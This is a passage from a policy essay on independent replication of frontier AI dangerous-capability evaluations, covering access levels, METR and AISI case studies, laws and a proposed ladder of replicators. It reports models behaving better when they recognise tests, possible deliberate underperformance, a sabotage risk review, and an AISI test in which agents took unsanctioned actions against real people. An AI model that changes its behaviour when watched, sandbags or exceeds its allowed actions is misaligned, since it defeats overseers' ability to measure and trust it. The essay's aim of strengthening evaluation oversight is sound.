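Permission to change a model's internals gets the worst ratings, including a high risk of tampering. The row for evaluation data and results is closest to what a replicator needs and is one of the two with the lowest overall risk. Its only high rating is for accidental exposure. That fits the idea of showing elicitation methods to a few careful teams, since the main danger is a leak.

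The ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Few of their real examples involve evaluators. The closest is Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023 and which soon appeared in full on a public file-sharing network. Google's funding is also a reason for some caution, because a developer benefits if outside access looks dangerous. But Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and for protections that match each kind of access.

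One of the protections they suggest, contracts that require evaluators to destroy data, would get in the way of replication. Destroying data makes sense as a protection against theft, but if the evaluator deletes its transcripts and the developer keeps the only copy, nobody independent can later recompute the score. The third party that holds the sealed plan should keep the logs as well.

### The case for deeper access

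Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one experiment with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the o3 model. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Evaluators can't run this experiment with ordinary black-box access because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

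Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs that it recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, but it put this into words in only 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to see internal states by default whenever they have reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms.

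Apollo is not neutral here, because it carries out such evaluations and would use the access it asks for. Its evidence also concerns deception, not whether a model can help make a weapon. A model that behaves better when tested might also hide an ability, but these figures don't measure how often that happens.

Its most useful proposal for replication is that outside testers should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Anthropic, for example, has adjusted its models' internal states to make them less likely to treat a situation as a test. An outside team that can't do the same can't repeat the results, however much time it has.

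### Independent tests and repeated tests

According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum gives outside evaluators three jobs: confirming that a developer's evaluations are sound, applying independent methods, and adding to the developer's own capacity. Only the first job calls for replication, and an evaluator can also attempt that job just by reading the developer's write-up.

Evaluators can expose a bad test by using an independent method, but not by repeating the same test. However, when two different tests give different scores, readers don't know whether the developer made a mistake or the tests measured different things. Repeating the developer's test helps show which explanation is right.

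In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests of misaligned behaviour on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published their own findings. The exercise showed that rivals can cooperate on testing, but neither company repeated a result that the other had reported, and the tests mostly covered model behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities.

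METR has reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports, starting with a 2025 pilot on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. METR's reviewers saw more than the public version, so they could comment on the redactions. They broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though they disagreed with parts of the argument. This review comes closest to the kind of attestation the STREAM standard accepts for withheld details. But METR was checking an argument, and reviewers doing that can't tell whether a low score came from careless elicitation unless the report describes the elicitation in detail.

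Charnock and colleagues note that when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI told METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is weak agreement, because the developer vouched for results that METR could not examine. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. There is no sign that they suppressed anything, but a reader can't rule it out.

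| Case | What the outsiders saw | What stayed hidden | Who controlled publication | Did the results agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Each other's released models, some safeguards relaxed | The models' weights | Each company published its own findings | No earlier result to compare |
| METR on Anthropic's pilot risk report, 2025 | A fuller version of the report | Some passages, from the public | METR published its own review | Broadly |
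| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's assurances | Details of OpenAI's own results | OpenAI had to approve the report | OpenAI said they did not conflict |

The British and American government institutes have also tested models together. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which includes results on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Joint work pools scarce skills, but if the two teams agree on their conclusions before publishing, readers cannot see where they differed. Readers would learn more if each institute lodged its own results with a third party before the two compared them.

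### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, without human help. AISI had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in response to reassess their resilience.

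An outsider can check some of this without access. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply with 95% confidence that the true success rate on this network is at least about 78%, because 0.78^12 is roughly 0.05. For GPT-6 Astra, 11 out of 11 gives a lower bound of about 76%. If the stopped run counts as a failure, the bound falls to about 66%. Readers can see that excluding this run makes little difference to the conclusion, but only because the run was disclosed.

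GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are useful too, because they show that the network was not so easy that any recent model could break in.

To repeat the test, a second team would need a copy of the network from AISI and suitable versions of the models from OpenAI, so either organization could prevent this. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. AISI also couldn't publish the whole network without spoiling it as a test.

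#### The setup error

AISI disclosed that a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start and adds that nobody was defending the network.

The error makes the models look more capable, while the usual worry about developers' own tests is that they make models look less capable. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error doesn't easily explain the gap between the models. It matters more for the claim that a model could start from the intended point and break into a network this well defended.

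If a dated plan specified the starting access, a checker could spot the difference between the planned and actual access even if the testers missed it, and readers could see that nobody had redefined the test afterwards. The plan wouldn't prevent the error. A second team that copied the whole set-up would copy the mistake too and get the same result. To catch it, the team would have to build the network from the written plan, as cascad's reviewers run a researcher's code in a separate environment.

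Replicating the test with the intended access would show how much the error mattered. Twelve runs at $168 each would cost only about $2,000 in computing, though staff time would add a good deal to that.

#### Two evaluators and one disputed word

Irregular, a private company that tests models for cyber risks, also evaluated GPT-6 Astra. It found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI saw the same model break into a network with strong security controls in every run it finished.

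These results don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular and AISI used different targets and may have used different budgets and software. The setup error may also have helped the model in AISI's test. But someone who relied on Irregular's test alone might have concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold. A model can reach that threshold by planning and carrying out novel attacks on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI said before release that it could not rule out that level for Astra, and AISI thinks its own result supports the rating for both models.

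Each evaluator could repeat the other's test to find out whether the difference comes from the targets or the testers. Settling beforehand what counts as a hardened target would have helped even more. OpenAI could register a description of the required defences, without naming any weakness in them, and ask outside evaluators to build targets that meet that description.

### What the law requires

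Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories promise independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as quoted by Hurel and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues read this as requiring at least AL1 but concede that the wording leaves room for disagreement. A signatory can go without outside evaluators if it searches for qualified ones and finds none, or if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. Signatories may remove sensitive material from the summaries they publish, but regulators receive fuller reports.

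California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to state how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Keeping that version is a helpful start for replication because it preserves the text a later checker would need, but the law gives outside evaluators no right to read it.

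New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). New York also permits redactions.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits will miss weak tests if auditors only confirm that a developer followed its written procedures.

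None of these rules clearly obliges a developer to let a second team repeat a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### A ladder of replicators

Developers could match each checker's access to what the checker needs to repeat, which would give a ladder with four rungs:

| Rung | What they see | What they can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Registered threshold, number of runs, scores, total elicitation effort | The arithmetic |
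| Vetted academics | Logs without hazardous content; the model on harmless proxy tasks | The analysis, and part of the test |
| Accredited evaluators | Prompts, tools, transcripts and a version without safeguards | The whole test, unless its content is classified |
| Government institute | Everything, including classified questions and a stored copy of the model | The whole test, including in a later dispute |

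Outside evaluators could catch most statistical mistakes and many kinds of selective reporting on the first two rungs, where the material isn't dangerous. Detecting weak elicitation requires the third rung. Evaluators would qualify for it by passing regular tests with known answers, as the chemical weapons laboratories do, rather than by reputation. Some nuclear and biological tests require the fourth rung, but it shouldn't be the only rung above the one for academics, because governments have interests of their own.

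#### Conflicts of interest and loss of access

A government may want its own country's companies to succeed. Hurel and colleagues report that the American institute's mandate shifted towards national security in 2025, and that its tasks now include looking for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. Such an institute can evaluate a Chinese model well and still face pressure to go easy on an American one. Private evaluators have a different problem, because their work depends on companies that can turn them away. Assigning one team of each kind to an important replication wouldn't remove either bias, but the two teams would be unlikely to have the same one.

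The risk of losing access is probably the more serious problem. Developers mostly give access voluntarily, so an evaluator that publishes an awkward finding may not get access to the next model. This can affect what evaluators write even if nobody makes a threat. Punishment would also be hard to prove. In 2026, after models went beyond their intended limits in tests at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing and focus them on higher-risk evaluations, according to CyberScoop. That looks like a sensible response to real accidents, but a company that wanted to shut out a critic could describe its decision the same way.

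Before the work begins, a contract could list the grounds for ending an evaluator's access and let a third party decide whether the developer has met them. The third party could also keep a public list of who has access to each model and when anyone lost it. A developer could still decline to renew a contract, so only a legal right of access would fully protect evaluators.

#### Leaks and accidents

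Every extra team adds some risk of a leak. If each team had a 1% chance a year of leaking an elicitation method, the chance of at least one leak a year would be about 4% with four teams and about 33% with forty. This is a good reason to keep the list of accredited evaluators short, and the best reason to keep hazardous prompts off the academic rung.

The tests can also cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation that the institute ran 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of finding it. A second team repeating the evaluation in the same way would have taken the same risk.

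This means that accreditation should cover a team's containment as well as its skill at elicitation, but it doesn't make replication too dangerous. AISI is better funded than most evaluators, and it still had to change its security afterwards. In October it published an update on those changes and the remaining work. A replicator should copy the test without copying an unsafe environment, and the plan should specify which parts of the set-up the replicator may change for safety.

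#### Too few experts

Hurel and colleagues call outside evaluation a nascent field, and the same few organisations keep appearing. AISI assessed 30 models in the two years to late 2025, or about one every three and a half weeks. It couldn't also repeat every developer's tests on every model.

Random selection would stretch the available experts further. Suppose a third party picks one in five registered evaluations for replication, after the developer has submitted its results, and a replication has a 70% chance of exposing a misleading score. Each misleading score then has a 14% chance of being exposed. A developer that submits ten of them escapes every time with probability

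(1 − 0.14)^10 ≈ 0.22

so it would probably be caught at least once. The highest-risk models should get a replication regardless, since a 14% chance of catching one dangerous mistake is far too low. Random selection also works only if developers register all their evaluations, and if the replicators can start quickly with a plan they have already read.

#### Models that change or disappear

The developer may have replaced the model by the time replicators start. Charnock and colleagues therefore want stable access, meaning that evaluators can keep using the same version after a newer one comes out.

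Even two versions under one name can give different results. A news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, describes AISI's tests of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on an earlier simulated network, in which the first version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. The newer version may well be better, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still arise by chance about 37% of the time. A replicator who got 6 out of 10 on an updated model couldn't tell whether the original testers had underperformed, the model had improved or the second team had been lucky.

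Keeping the exact version of the model removes one of those explanations, and more runs reduce the effect of chance. Open-weight models are the easiest to preserve, because anyone with enough storage can keep a copy. For a closed model, whoever stores the weights should also keep the original testers' tools. A model that can browse the web may still behave differently a year later because the websites have changed, so testers should record or simulate outside services where they can. If nobody has kept the model, a later checker can only recompute the score from the logs.
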